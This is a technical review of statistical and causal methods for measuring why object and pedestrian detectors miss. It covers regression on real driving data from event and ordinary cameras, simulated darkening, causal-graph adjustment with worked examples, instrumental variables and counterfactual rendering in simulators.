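In the basic model, one standard deviation of brightness changes the log-odds equally for everyone. To let this effect vary with size, the analyst adds an interaction term, the product of brightness and size, with its own coefficient β₄. The effect of brightness becomes β₂ + β₄ × size. With β₂ = 0.30 and β₄ = −0.15, it is 0.45 for someone one standard deviation smaller than average and 0.15 for someone one standard deviation larger.

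Whether two attributes interact, and in which direction, can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. In the stratification example, darkness added more percentage points to the miss rate of far pedestrians (30% to 34%) than to that of near ones (5% to 7%). But it multiplied the odds of a miss by 1.43 for near pedestrians and by only 1.20 for far ones. Percentage points are the right scale for working out how many more people the detector will miss.

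### Many frames of the same person

Ordinary regression treats every row of the table as independent. Video breaks this assumption because a detector that misses a person in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. Onyenweaku and colleagues had 269 detections of heavily occluded pedestrians from only 107 people, so they calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of people instead of detections.

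By the usual approximation, repetition multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between frames. At 30 frames per second, someone in view for two seconds appears in 60 frames. With ρ = 0.5, the true standard error is about 5.5 times the one from ordinary regression. Corrections of this size occur in practice. In *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026), accounting for repeated trips by the same travellers made the standard errors 3.5 to 5.1 times larger.

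One remedy is to keep the coefficients and calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for any correlation between frames of the same person. Another is to fit a mixed model, which adds a random term uⱼ to the log-odds for person j. This term accounts for whatever makes the person easy or hard to detect in every frame, such as clothing or background. *A sequential reduction method for inference in generalized linear mixed models* (2013) says that these models are difficult to fit when outcomes are yes or no and each group has few observations, as with the 107 occluded people.

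Few studies use regression to analyze missed pedestrians, and none seems to use a mixed-effects model. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026), which studies people who inspect images for flaws, offers a good template. Its model has one random term for the flaw, one for the inspector and one for the combination of the two. With pedestrians in place of flaws and detectors in place of inspectors, the same model would separate pedestrians who are hard for every detector to find from those who are hard for only one.

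A mixed model normally assumes that the random terms are unrelated to the attributes. This assumption fails if, for example, the people recorded at night also wear clothes that are harder to detect. Giving each video its own fixed intercept avoids the assumption for differences between videos, because the model compares only objects within the same video. But the model can't estimate the effect of any attribute that stays constant throughout each video, as lighting often does.

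*Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026) took the fixed-intercept approach with birds filmed by stationary cameras. One detector, RT-DETR, found 83.5% of very small birds and 90.4% of all birds, yet its coefficient for size was only −0.04. The intercepts may have absorbed part of the effect of size, since birds filmed by the same camera are probably similar in size. Another detector missed only 3% of the birds, and its brightness coefficient was −5.29, which would divide the odds of detection by about 200 for each standard deviation increase in brightness. The paper warns that so few misses make the coefficients unstable, and it calls all the coefficients associations rather than causal effects.

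Regression on single frames also ignores how long a miss lasts. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied how often production cars report that they have lost the lane markings, and separated how often a loss starts from how long it lasts. The same distinction matters for pedestrians. A detector that misses people in 20% of frames could lose them for 2 or 3 frames at a time, or for 25. At 30 frames per second, the shorter gaps last at most a tenth of a second and the longer ones about 0.8 seconds.

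### The regression on real driving data

Feng and Zhou used recordings from *PEOD*, a dataset by Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025). An ordinary colour camera and an event camera recorded through the same windscreen along the same optical path, so a box drawn in one image fits the other.

Each pixel of an event camera stores the logarithm of the light level when it last sent a signal. It sends another signal, called an event, only when the light has changed by more than a set proportion, typically 10% to 50% (Gallego, Delbrück et al., *Event-based Vision*, 2019). The event contains the pixel's position, the time, and whether the light rose or fell. If a coat reflects half as much light as the wall behind it, its edge produces the same proportional change at noon and at dusk. The camera therefore works over a much wider range of light than an ordinary one. But either the object or the camera must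 move, and the events include noise.

Feng and Zhou recorded each object's box area, the mean grey level of the whole frame, and the object's speed across the image in pixels per frame. They counted an object as found if a detector produced a box of the right class with a confidence of at least 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.5. They fitted a separate regression for each detector. The last column below shows their coefficients converted into changes from a 50% detection rate.

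| One standard deviation more | Detector | Coefficient | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log box area | All detectors | +1.7 to +1.9 | 85–87% |
| Log brightness | Ordinary camera | +0.30 | 57% |
| Log brightness | Event cameras | +0.08 to +0.09 | 52% |
| Log speed | Ordinary camera | −0.60 | 35% |
| Log speed | Event camera, EvRT-DETR | −0.36 | 41% |
| Log speed | Event camera, SMamba | −0.42 | 40% |

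Leaving size out of the regression would make speed look less harmful than it is, because nearby objects are larger and usually cross the image faster.

The size coefficient is harder to interpret for pedestrians. Persons are one of six classes and make up 20% of the test objects, while cars make up 56%. The regression has no term for class, so if people are harder to detect than cars for other reasons, part of that difference counts as an effect of size.

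The brightness results may not apply to people either. The ordinary camera's detector found 47% of people in well-lit frames and 38% in low light, while EvRT-DETR, the event detector, found 50% and 69%. Darkness is unlikely to have helped EvRT-DETR, but the people in the dark recordings may have been closer or less occluded. The labels may also explain the difference. In poor light, the annotators drew boxes on grey images reconstructed from events, so a person who produced too few events might have no box, and failing to detect that person would not count as a miss.

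The brightness measure is also crude. It is the mean grey level of the whole frame, so a pedestrian under a street lamp gets the same value as one in the shadows beside it. The camera may also have brightened the image before the measurement, so a dim scene can count as well lit. Zhang and colleagues instead measured contrast inside each pedestrian's box.

### Speed has different effects in light and dark

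The regression uses one speed coefficient for all lighting conditions, but the raw detection rates suggest that speed and lighting interact strongly. The table covers objects with a box area between 32² and 96² px. "Fast" means moving more than 20 px per frame.

| | Low light, nearly still | Low light, fast | Well lit, nearly still | Well lit, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 43% | 19% | about 77% | 11% |
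| EvRT-DETR | 66% | 60% | 83% | 39% |

For the ordinary camera, the log-odds fall from nearly still to fast objects by 1.2 in low light and by 3.3 in good light. Feng and Zhou attribute the decline in low light to motion blur from long exposures. This is plausible, but it can't explain why the decline is steeper in good light, where exposures should be shorter.

The well-lit fast group has only 114 objects, and since the dataset has 30 labelled frames per second, these could be just a few vehicles. They also appear in different scenes from the low-light objects. An interaction term would describe the pattern better than a single speed coefficient, but it would not show whether light or the choice of scenes is responsible.

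### How precise are the coefficients?

Every 95% interval in the regression is narrower than ±0.04. One would expect intervals this narrow if the 52,211 objects were independent, but they come from only 24 test sequences, about 2,200 objects per sequence. Lighting varies mostly between sequences, so the effective sample size for brightness is much closer to 24 than to 52,211.

If the true intervals were five times as wide, at up to ±0.2, the ordinary camera's coefficient of 0.30 would still be above zero, but the event cameras' coefficients of 0.08 and 0.09 would be indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the sensors may be more reliable, because both saw the same objects and a difficult scene affects both.

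Feng and Zhou did resample whole sequences to get intervals for average precision. EvRT-DETR led by 5.9 points in low light, with an interval from 3.5 to 10.8. In well-lit frames the interval ran from −3.1 to 9.8, so it is unclear which sensor was better there. The same resampling would give more realistic intervals for the regression.

### Darkening identical scenes

To hold the scene constant, Feng and Zhou darkened six of the brighter test sequences by up to seven stops, each of which halves the light. For the ordinary camera, they estimated the light behind each pixel, reduced it, added the random noise that a real sensor would produce, and amplified the result by a factor of up to 16, as a camera does automatically. They then ran the detector on the darkened images without retraining it.

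| Darkening | Light left | Average precision kept, ordinary camera |
|---|---|---|
| 3 stops | 1/8 | 87% |
| 6 stops | 1/64 | 36% |
| 7 stops | 1/128 | 18% |

Amplifying the signal 16 times makes up for four stops of lost light, so up to that point the image stays about as bright as before but gets noisier. Beyond four stops, it also gets darker. The noise also grows relative to the signal. If a pixel collects 1,000 electrons in normal light, random variation in the light contributes noise of √1,000 ≈ 32 electrons and the simulated electronics add 5, so the signal is about 31 times the combined noise. After three stops, it is still 10 times the noise. After seven stops, the pixel collects only 8 electrons, and the signal is 1.4 times the noise.

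A linear brightness term can't represent this pattern, because it lowers the log-odds by the same amount at every stop. Suppose the detection rate were 70% in normal light and fell in the same proportions as average precision, which is a different measure. It would be 61% after three stops, 25% after six and 13% after seven. The log-odds would fall by 0.13 per stop over the first three stops, by 0.5 per stop over the next three, and by 0.8 over the last. A straight line from start to end falls by 0.4 per stop, so it would overstate the harm of dusk (the first three stops) threefold and understate the harm of the last stop by half.

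The analyst can let the slope change at the camera's gain limit, or fit a smooth curve. Both methods need objects at intermediate light levels, because if most recordings are either bright or very dark, many curves will fit them equally well. Too much light can also harm detection. The ordinary camera's average precision was 39.7% in well-lit frames but 23.8% in overexposed ones.

The event camera's result depends on an assumption about noise. After six to seven stops of darkening, EvRT-DETR kept 77% to 80% of its average precision if darkness only removed events, but 33% to 49% if the noise stayed at its daytime level. Even the lower range is better than the ordinary camera's result, but the loss is larger than the negligible effect that a coefficient of 0.08 suggests. Further tests in the same study suggest that the main problem is the combination of few real events and added noise.

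The event half of the experiment is also not fully controlled. At 6.7 stops, Feng and Zhou kept 38% of events because low-light frames in the dataset contained 38% as many clustered events as well-lit frames. The low-light and well-lit frames show different scenes, so some of the difference may come from emptier roads or slower traffic rather than the light level.

In the real recordings, the ordinary camera's average precision in low light was 54% of its value in well-lit frames, although the low-light frames were typically 6.7 stops darker. The simulation would predict between 18% and 36%. Feng and Zhou suggest that the real camera could compensate for more than four stops, and that street lamps and headlights light some objects at night. The simulated darkening dims the whole image equally and leaves out the extra motion blur of a longer exposure, so it doesn't test the speed coefficient.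 Its results also combine all six classes, so they don't show how many pedestrians the detector would lose at each stop.

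## Can a causal graph turn recorded data into estimates of effects?

Feng and Zhou could darken a recorded image, but they couldn't have moved the people in it farther away. For most attributes of recorded pedestrians, an analyst has to use the data without changing it. A causal graph shows which attributes to adjust for, and a formula then converts miss rates in the recorded data into an estimate of the miss rate if someone changed the attribute under study. In a test on artificially corrupted photographs, where the researchers knew the true effects, these estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average. But the researchers had a record of every factor that mattered, which is rare with driving data.

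### The back-door criterion

Take a small graph with four variables:

```
road type   →  darkness, distance
darkness    →  missed detection
distance    →  missed detection
```

Darkness here means the hour of recording, so distance doesn't affect it. Two paths connect darkness with missed detections. One is the direct arrow, which represents the effect of darkness. The other runs backwards from darkness to road type, then forwards through distance to missed detections. This second path makes darkness and missed detections rise together, even though it isn't part of the effect of darkness.

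Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gave a rule for choosing attributes that remove such associations. A set of attributes Z satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if it meets two conditions:

- Z contains no consequence of X, direct or indirect.
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X.

Holding an attribute constant blocks a path through it, except at a collider, which blocks the path unless the analyst holds it or one of its consequences constant. If Z meets both conditions, the adjustment formula gives the effect:

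P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

This is the same calculation as direct standardisation, but the graph now justifies the choice of strata. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive the formula by cutting the arrows into X, here darkness, because setting darkness by hand overrides its usual causes. Cutting the arrow from road type to darkness changes neither the mix of road types nor the miss rate for each combination of road type and darkness. The formula averages those miss rates over that mix.

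Suppose half the pedestrians are on city streets and half on country roads. In the city, 20% of them appear in dark recordings and 20% are far away. In the country, 80% appear in dark recordings and 70% are far away, in both light and dark recordings. The detector misses 5% of near pedestrians and 30% of far ones in the light, and 10% of near pedestrians and 40% of far ones in the dark.

| | City | Country | As recorded | Adjusted for road type |
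|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 22.5% | 12.5% | 16.25% |
| Dark | 16% | 31% | 28% | 23.5% |
| Difference | 6 points | 8.5 points | 15.5 points | 7.25 points |

In the recorded data, 80% of the pedestrians in the dark are on country roads, so the overall miss rate in the dark is 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 31% = 28%. The adjustment gives each road type half the weight, both in the light and in the dark. The average causal effect of darkness is then 7.25 percentage points, less than half the raw difference.

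Distance also blocks the back-door path, so the analyst could adjust for distance instead, without data on road type. Across both road types, 55% of pedestrians are near and 45% are far. The adjusted rates are 0.55 × 10% + 0.45 × 40% = 23.5% in the dark and 0.55 × 5% + 0.45 × 30% = 16.25% in the light, the same as before.

An analyst with data on both distance and road type can check the graph by comparing the estimates from adjusting for each. If they differ by more than chance, the graph is wrong. For example, country roads might have dark hedges behind the pedestrians, which would add an arrow from road type to missed detection. Adjusting for distance would then leave a back-door path open, while adjusting for road type would still block every such path. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence, since several graphs can imply it.

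Adjusting for an attribute can also create a bias. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives an abstract example in which holding one variable constant blocks one back-door path and opens another. This could happen with driving data if a recording team used country roads on late shifts and whenever it drove its older car, which has a scratched lens. Any country recording made in daylight must come from the older car. If the analyst compares dark and daylight recordings on country roads only, the scratched lens raises the miss rate in daylight and makes darkness look less harmful than it is. Adjusting for both the car and the road type solves the problem, as does adjusting for the shift alone.

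### Predicting every case twice

With many attributes to adjust for, the strata soon become too small. The analyst can instead train a model m that predicts misses from darkness and the attributes in Z and, as with logistic regression, average the difference between its predictions for each pedestrian in the dark and in the light:

average causal effect ≈ (1/n) × Σᵢ [m(dark, zᵢ) − m(light, zᵢ)]

In the example, the difference is 6 points for each city pedestrian and 8.5 for each country pedestrian, so the average is again 7.25. The model can also be a random forest, in which case the analyst doesn't have to specify curves and interactions, but the data still need overlap.

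### A raw comparison can point the wrong way

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) shows how a raw comparison can lead to a bad design decision. It uses a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. In its example, which uses invented numbers, a camera detector misses 5.5% of all objects but only 4.8% of brightly lit ones. The rate is lower for brightly lit objects because bright light usually comes with sunshine, and the detector does better in sunshine anyway. If every object were brightly lit and the weather stayed the same, the overall miss rate would rise to 5.85%.

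An engineer who trusted the raw comparison might brighten every image before detection, which would raise the miss rate to 5.66%. Adjusting brightness towards a medium level would lower the miss rate to 5.39%.

A larger network in the same paper describes a system with two sensors. Eliminating occlusion would reduce this system's miss rate by a factor of 1.97. Dividing the overall miss rate by the rate for unoccluded objects gives a higher figure, 2.49, because unoccluded objects also tend to be larger and in lighter traffic. Gansch and colleagues say that the approach still needs validation with real data.

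In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) filled in such tables from about 20,000 real LiDAR examples, recorded mostly on highways near Stuttgart. But they use "causal inference" to mean calculating how likely each condition was, given that the detector had missed an object. That probability is useful for diagnosis, but it depends on how common each condition is, so it doesn't measure an effect.

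### A test with known effects

To test how accurate such estimates are, researchers need data with known effects. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, produced such data by corrupting photographs. They drew ten random graphs, each with five corruptions such as noise, blur, pixelation or a change in contrast, and a 50% chance of an arrow between any two. An arrow from blur to noise means that the severity of the noise depends on that of the blur. For each graph, they corrupted 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification, with severities of 0, 1 or 2. They then ran three classifiers on the photographs, none of them trained on corrupted images.

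To get the true effect of blur, for example, they removed all arrows into blur and set it to 0 in every image. They redrew the other severities, created the images and measured accuracy. Then they did the same with blur at 1 and took the difference in accuracy. For the estimate, they used only the original images, chose which attributes to adjust for from the graph, and used a random forest to make the two predictions per image.

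The mean error over all graphs and corruptions was 0.91 percentage points for the classifier ConvNeXt-B, 0.76 for ResNet50 and 0.79 for Swin-B. The true effects for ConvNeXt-B average about 7 points, so a typical error was about an eighth of a typical effect. Errors of this size can still change which cause ranks first. In one graph, altered saturation lowered ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by 8.1 points and pixelation lowered it by 6.9, but the estimates were 7.4 and 8.2, so pixelation wrongly appeared more harmful.

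The true effect of a corruption also varied greatly between graphs, and often differed from its effect when it was the only corruption. The table shows how accuracy changes when severity rises from 0 to 1, using figures from an earlier version of the paper by Drenkow and colleagues.

| Corruption and classifier | Alone | Linked with others |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast, ConvNeXt-B | −7.2 points | −19.2 to −28.9 points |
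| Brightness, ConvNeXt-B | −4.4 points | −8.5 to +0.3 points |
| Impulse noise, ResNet50 | −29.1 points | −6.3 to −12.5 points |

One likely reason for the smaller effect of noise is that the other corruptions had already caused many errors. ResNet50 classified 76.1% of the clean photographs correctly, but its average accuracy in the ten graphs ranged from 28% to 49%, so there were fewer correct answers that noise could turn into errors. The larger effect of contrast could arise because noise causes more errors when contrast is low. Where an arrow leads from contrast to another corruption, the total effect of contrast also includes the effect of the resulting change in that corruption.

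Darkening clear images of unobstructed pedestrians may overestimate or underestimate how much darkness harms detection on the road, where blur and occlusion often accompany it. An average causal effect depends on both the detector and the conditions in the dataset, so it can change when the same detector is used in another city.

Drenkow and colleagues also applied the method to rendered scenes in which the virtual camera's settings were linked, as they are in a real camera. Two networks that divide a scene into objects had nearly equal average scores, 57.8% and 57.5%, but the estimated effect of lighting was 12.7 points for one and 3.1 for the other.

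### Wrong arrows and unrecorded causes

Nobody can be sure of the graph for real driving data, so the researchers repeated their estimates with deliberately wrong graphs. Removing up to four arrows increased the mean error by about 0.4 points for each classifier. Adding up to four increased it by at most 0.04 points. The largest increase was 1.6 points, from 1.2 to 2.8, for ConvNeXt-B on one of the graphs with arrows missing.

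The result for added arrows follows from the back-door criterion. Attributes that block every back-door path in a graph with extra arrows also block them all in the true graph. The analyst adjusts for more than necessary, but the estimate stays valid. It is therefore usually safer to draw a doubtful arrow than to leave it out, if its direction is clear and the extra attributes are recorded. The experiment didn't include reversed arrows, which can make a mediator look like a confounder.

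The result for missing arrows may not hold for driving data, where confounding can be much stronger. These random graphs have about five arrows on average, so removing four eliminates most of the adjustment. If the estimates hardly worsened, the raw comparisons were probably nearly right to begin with. For one graph, removing arrows even made the estimates slightly more accurate for all three classifiers. In the road type example, by contrast, deleting just the arrow from road type to darkness would leave the analyst with the raw difference of 15.5 points instead of the adjusted 7.25.

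An unrecorded common cause biases an estimate in the same way as a recorded one that the analyst fails to adjust for. The errors would therefore stay small if the unrecorded cause were as weak as those in the experiment, but not if it were as strong as road type in the example. An unrecorded cause is also harder to deal with. When every factor is recorded, the analyst can try several plausible graphs and see whether the estimate changes, as Drenkow and colleagues suggest. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that when a common cause is unrecorded, the analyst can't block the path that runs through it.

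Drenkow and colleagues used simulated corruptions because they found no public benchmark with enough information about camera settings, such as exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity. Publishers often strip these details from the files. The experiment also used image classifiers and corrupted whole photographs, so it doesn't show how well the method would separate distance from occlusion for a pedestrian who fills a small part of the image.

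*teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)* (2026), a causal analysis of events in dashcam recordings, shows how much information real data can lack. The videos did not reveal the road surface, the severity of the weather or drivers' intentions, so the paper presents its estimates as plausible explanations rather than definitive causal claims. Ignoring the graph sometimes produced larger effects with narrower confidence intervals, which could make these less trustworthy estimates look more precise.

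### A network built from physics

Engineers can also fill in a graph with assumed effects and use it to predict failures. Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, built a Bayesian network that links road and weather conditions to three kinds of camera error:

- **Missed vehicles.** Fog, rain, spray and lens scratches reduce contrast, and darkness adds noise. The model treats a contrast-to-noise ratio below 3 as too low for detection and one above 6 as normally sufficient.
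- **Wrong size or position.** Raindrops and hot air blur the edges of a vehicle, which changes its apparent size and therefore its estimated distance.
- **Merged vehicles.** When two vehicles overlap in the image, non-maximum suppression can remove one of the boxes.

The team took these links from physics, engineering knowledge and rules of thumb, and left calibration with real sensor data for later. They added the predicted errors to a simulation in which a driver-assistance function controlled the car. In darkness, the camera repeatedly lost a stationary car ahead, but the function braked almost as it did with perfect sensing. In fog and rain, the car's acceleration became uneven, but its speed hardly changed. The only clear driving error was unnecessary braking, which happened when the vehicle ahead left the lane and the camera merged it with the next one.

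These results show which errors the braking function tolerates if the assumed probabilities are right, but not how often darkness or fog causes a miss. All the targets were vehicles, so the simulation also doesn't show what would happen if the camera briefly lost a pedestrian.

### Working around a hidden cause

If a common cause is unrecorded, the analyst may be able to use an instrumental variable, which affects the attribute under study, affects the outcome only through that attribute, and shares no common cause with the outcome. Suppose street lamps fail at random, and each failure lowers the light on nearby pedestrians by two stops and raises their miss rate by 4 percentage points. Dividing 4 by 2 gives an effect of 2 percentage points per stop, even if nobody recorded the pedestrians' clothing.

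The estimate would be wrong if people avoided the dark stretch of road or crossed elsewhere. The division also assumes a linear effect, but in Feng and Zhou's experiment the harm per stop grew as the light fell, so an estimate from lamp failures would apply only to similar light levels.

In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), Foster, Hierons and colleagues used this approach to test whether a newer version of the CARLA simulator needed more computing time per second of simulated driving. The amount of traffic can affect both simulation length and computing time, but CARLA doesn't log it by default. They used route length as the instrument, assuming that a longer route increases computing time only by making the simulated drive longer.

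For one driving program, the instrument gave estimates of about 4.5 seconds to compute a simulated second in the old version and 6.8 in the new one. Foster and colleagues also obtained the traffic counts to compare these estimates with conventional adjustment for traffic, which gave 4.5 and 6.7. Across four driving programs and both versions, the instrumental estimates differed from the adjusted ones by 0.05 to 0.59 seconds. Unadjusted estimates differed from the adjusted ones by at most 0.006 seconds. Traffic therefore caused almost no confounding here, and the instrument only made the estimates less accurate. The study doesn't show how well the method works when a hidden cause is strong.

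The same study looked at interactions, which it calls effect modification. CARLA's driving score multiplies the completed share of the route by a penalty for infractions and by the share driven within the lane. With an interaction term in the regression, every penalty the researchers could estimate matched the official value. Without that term, one program's penalty factor was estimated at 0.48 instead of 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.54 instead of 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, so two correct penalties failed the test. The researchers knew the scoring formula in advance, but no such formula exists for a pedestrian detector, so an analyst has to look for interactions in the data.

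Foster and colleagues also tested whether the model of car affects infractions. The testers choose the car, so no arrow points into it and there is no back-door path to block. One driving program did slightly better in a small BMW than in a larger Lincoln, although it should have driven both equally well. Some test scenarios started the car in a position that was already an infraction, such as just in front of a red light, and this happened less often with the smaller car. The choice of car therefore affected the number of infractions through the car's starting position, not through the way the program drove.

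## How can simulation change one attribute and hold the rest fixed?

A driving simulator stores each scene as a list of objects, positions, lights and camera settings. In counterfactual rendering, an analyst changes one entry in that list, renders the scene again and checks whether the detector still finds the pedestrian. This shows what recorded data can't, such as whether the detector would have found a pedestrian recorded at noon if she had stood in the same place at midnight. Because the analyst sets the attribute, road type and recording time can't influence it, so they no longer confound the comparison. But some attributes can't change without changing others, and the measured effect applies to rendered images, which a detector may handle differently from photographs.

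### Rendering the same scene twice

The procedure has five steps.

1. Stop the simulation at one moment and save everything in it: the position and pose of each object, the weather, the camera settings and the seed of each random number generator.
2. Render the image, run the detector and record whether it finds the chosen pedestrian.
3. Load the saved scene again and change one attribute.
4. Render the second image, run the same detector at the same confidence threshold and record the outcome.
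5. Repeat this for many scenes and compare the two outcomes within each pair.

The seed matters because simulators use random numbers for things like sensor noise and clothing, so a new seed might give the pedestrian in the second image a different coat. Stopping the simulation matters because the two scenes can become different as they run. If simulated drivers slow down at night, the cars will be in different places ten seconds later, and one of them may hide the pedestrian. Foster and colleagues had a similar problem when changing the car model also changed how the test started.

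### Counting the pairs that change

Suppose an analyst renders 1,000 pedestrians by day and again at night.

| | Found at night | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Found by day | 740 | 60 |
| Missed by day | 10 | 190 |

The miss rate rises from 20% to 25%, so the average causal effect of darkness in these scenes is (60 − 10) / 1,000 = 5 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain it. If darkness made no difference on balance, each of the 70 changed pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

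(60 − 10)² / (60 + 10) = 2,500 / 70 ≈ 35.7

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of cases, and a value as high as 35.7 in fewer than one case in a hundred million.

The 95% interval for the effect is about 3.4 to 6.6 points. With 1,000 pedestrians by day and 1,000 different ones at night, the same miss rates would give an interval of 1.3 to 8.7 points, and the analyst would need about five times as many people for the same precision. Both intervals assume that the pedestrians are independent, so if the 1,000 pairs come from only 20 streets, the analyst should resample whole streets.

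Each pair shows the same person in the same place, so the table also shows how individual outcomes changed. Darkness turned 60 detections into misses and 10 misses into detections. Some of these pedestrians may have had confidence scores so close to the threshold that any small change would have altered the outcome. To check, the analyst can render the daytime scenes again with new sensor noise and no other change. If 8 pedestrians switch in each direction, noise may explain most of the 10 new detections and a few of the 60 new misses, but not the net increase of 50 misses.

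### Attributes that cannot change alone

Moving a pedestrian from 20 m to 40 m halves their height in the image. An estimate of the total effect of distance should include this change. To estimate the direct effect, the analyst has to keep pixel height constant, and every way of doing so changes something else. The table shows the options for a camera 1.5 m above the road, aimed horizontally, with a focal length of 2,000 px.

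| | Height in the image | Feet below horizon | Head above horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 m adult at 20 m | 170 px | 150 px | 20 px |
| Same adult at 40 m | 85 px | 75 px | 10 px |
| Same adult at 40 m, focal length doubled | 170 px | 150 px | 20 px |
| Adult scaled up to 3.4 m, at 40 m | 170 px | 75 px | 95 px |

Doubling the focal length restores the pedestrian's image almost exactly, but it also magnifies the surroundings. A 6 m house standing 10 m behind the pedestrian grows from 400 to 480 px. If the image is 1,920 px wide, the field of view narrows from 51° to 27°, so parked cars and other context disappear from the edges.

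Scaling up the body leaves the lens and the surroundings unchanged but makes the person unrealistically tall. The head is now 95 px above the horizon, where an adult's head would never appear at that size in this camera's images. A detector that has learned where people usually appear might miss the person because of this unusual position. Using figures of different natural heights avoids this problem, but children and adults also have different proportions.

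Engineers may find the comparison between the second and third rows most useful. The person stays at 40 m and only the lens changes, so the difference in miss rate shows how many more distant pedestrians the detector would find with a longer lens.

Occlusion raises a different difficulty because hiding part of a person requires adding an object. A van in front of someone's legs also adds edges and a shadow to the image. A third rendering can place the van next to the pedestrian without covering them, so that the difference between the two van scenes is mostly the effect of being hidden. The type of object also matters. If another pedestrian is in front, non-maximum suppression may remove the box of the person behind, which wouldn't happen with a van. An analyst reporting the effect of occlusion therefore needs to specify the occluding object.

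Night also changes several things at once. If an analyst turns off the simulated sun without turning on the lamps or adjusting the camera's exposure, the scene will be darker than most real nights.

### Shrinking, hiding and turning objects

*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) was one of the first large studies to use this approach. It tested classifiers on household objects. The researchers placed 92 object models in a simulated kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting and rendered 272,000 images. They varied one attribute at a time: the object's size, its rotation, the camera's height, the camera's position around the object, or the position of an occluder.

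They wanted to compare two families of networks. ConvNext networks are convolutional, which means they process an image starting from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Swin networks are transformers, which learn how much weight to give different parts of the image. Each ConvNext had a Swin counterpart of about the same size and nearly the same accuracy on photographs.

For each network, Ruiz and colleagues took the images it classified correctly under easy reference conditions, changed one attribute, and measured the share it still classified correctly. In the pedestrian example, this share would be 740 of 800, or 92.5%. The 10 people the detector found only at night would not count.

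They chose this measure because networks trained on photographs differ in how accurately they classify rendered images. The largest ConvNext and Swin networks classified 86.6% and 86.3% of real test photographs correctly, but only 43.1% and 36.3% of the rendered images. Counting losses only among the images each network classified correctly before the change removes much of that difference, but it also means that each network is measured on a different set of images. Suppose network A is right on 90 of 100 images under easy conditions and on 72 after the change, while network B is right on the 70 easiest and then on 60. B keeps 86% of its correct answers and A only 80%, although A is still right on more images.

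When the objects shrank, ConvNext kept far more of its correct answers than Swin in three of the five pairs of networks, and the other two pairs were about equal. Swin did slightly better with occlusion, especially when the occluder stood directly in front of the object. Ruiz and colleagues also deleted random patches from real photographs, and Swin again did better, by a wide margin once more than half of the image was gone. Because the two tests hide things in very different ways, their agreement makes it less likely that Swin's advantage depends on the particular occluders. Views from directly above were hard for every network, and the best one kept about 73% of the answers it got right at a camera angle of 45°.

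In the test of viewpoint, a second attribute changed along with the first. Moving the camera around the object also changed the lighting, because a bright window was behind the object from some positions and behind the camera from others. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which the camera stayed still and the object turned. ConvNext still led on average, but by less, which suggests that part of its lead in the first test came from handling the lighting better.

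None of this transfers directly to pedestrian detectors, which have to locate people as well as recognise them, and newer networks may behave differently.

### Editing simulated traffic

*Causal Scene BERT* (Resnick, Litany and colleagues, 2022) makes single changes to street scenes in the CARLA simulator to find groups of difficult scenes before a car meets them on the road. Each scene is represented by a scene graph, the simulator's structured list of objects and attributes. A masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks in a sequence, learns from ordinary scenes which values are plausible. It then replaces one entry at a time, for example by turning a car into a bicycle or sunshine into rain.

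They made one such edit in each of 10,000 scenes and scored the detector before and after. An image's score was the average, over all predicted boxes, of the box's confidence multiplied by its overlap with a real object. An edit counted as harmful if it lowered the score by at least 0.2. If a change in the opposite direction, such as from a bicycle to a car, raised the score by at least 0.2, it counted against the bicycle.

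| Value | Harmful edits | Edits tried |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback bicycle | 24.4% | 123 |
| Dark and cloudy | 19.4% | 36 |
| Gazelle bicycle | 18.9% | 122 |
| Vehicle facing the camera | 15% | 20 |
| Tesla Cybertruck | 6.4% | 94 |
| Citroën C3 | 1.6% | 188 |
| Mercedes CCC | 1.0% | 206 |

The researchers then built a separate test set for each group. The detector did badly on the bicycles and the rotated vehicles, as expected, but the researchers were surprised that it did well in dark, cloudy weather. A possible reason is that the percentages count only the harmful edits, which is like reporting the 60 new misses in the pedestrian example without subtracting the 10 new detections. If darkness greatly raised the score in some scenes and greatly lowered it in others, it would rank high in the table even if its average effect were near zero.

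Editing one entry can also change more than one thing in the image. Replacing a car with a smaller bicycle may reveal another vehicle that the car had hidden, and the detector may miss that vehicle instead. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that they narrowed down the causes but did not find the exact ones. They excluded location changes from their results because these often moved the vehicle out of view, and because the outcome depended on what had been behind it.

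As a further test, the researchers retrained the detector after adding images of five difficult groups, including three kinds of bicycle, to the 10,000 original training images. Average precision on the bicycles rose from below 30% to above 50%, with no loss on ordinary scenes. When they instead added images on which the detector scored badly for any reason, precision on the bicycles reached only about 43%. For the rotated vehicles, however, these unsorted images worked better, giving a score in the high 50s instead of the low 50s.

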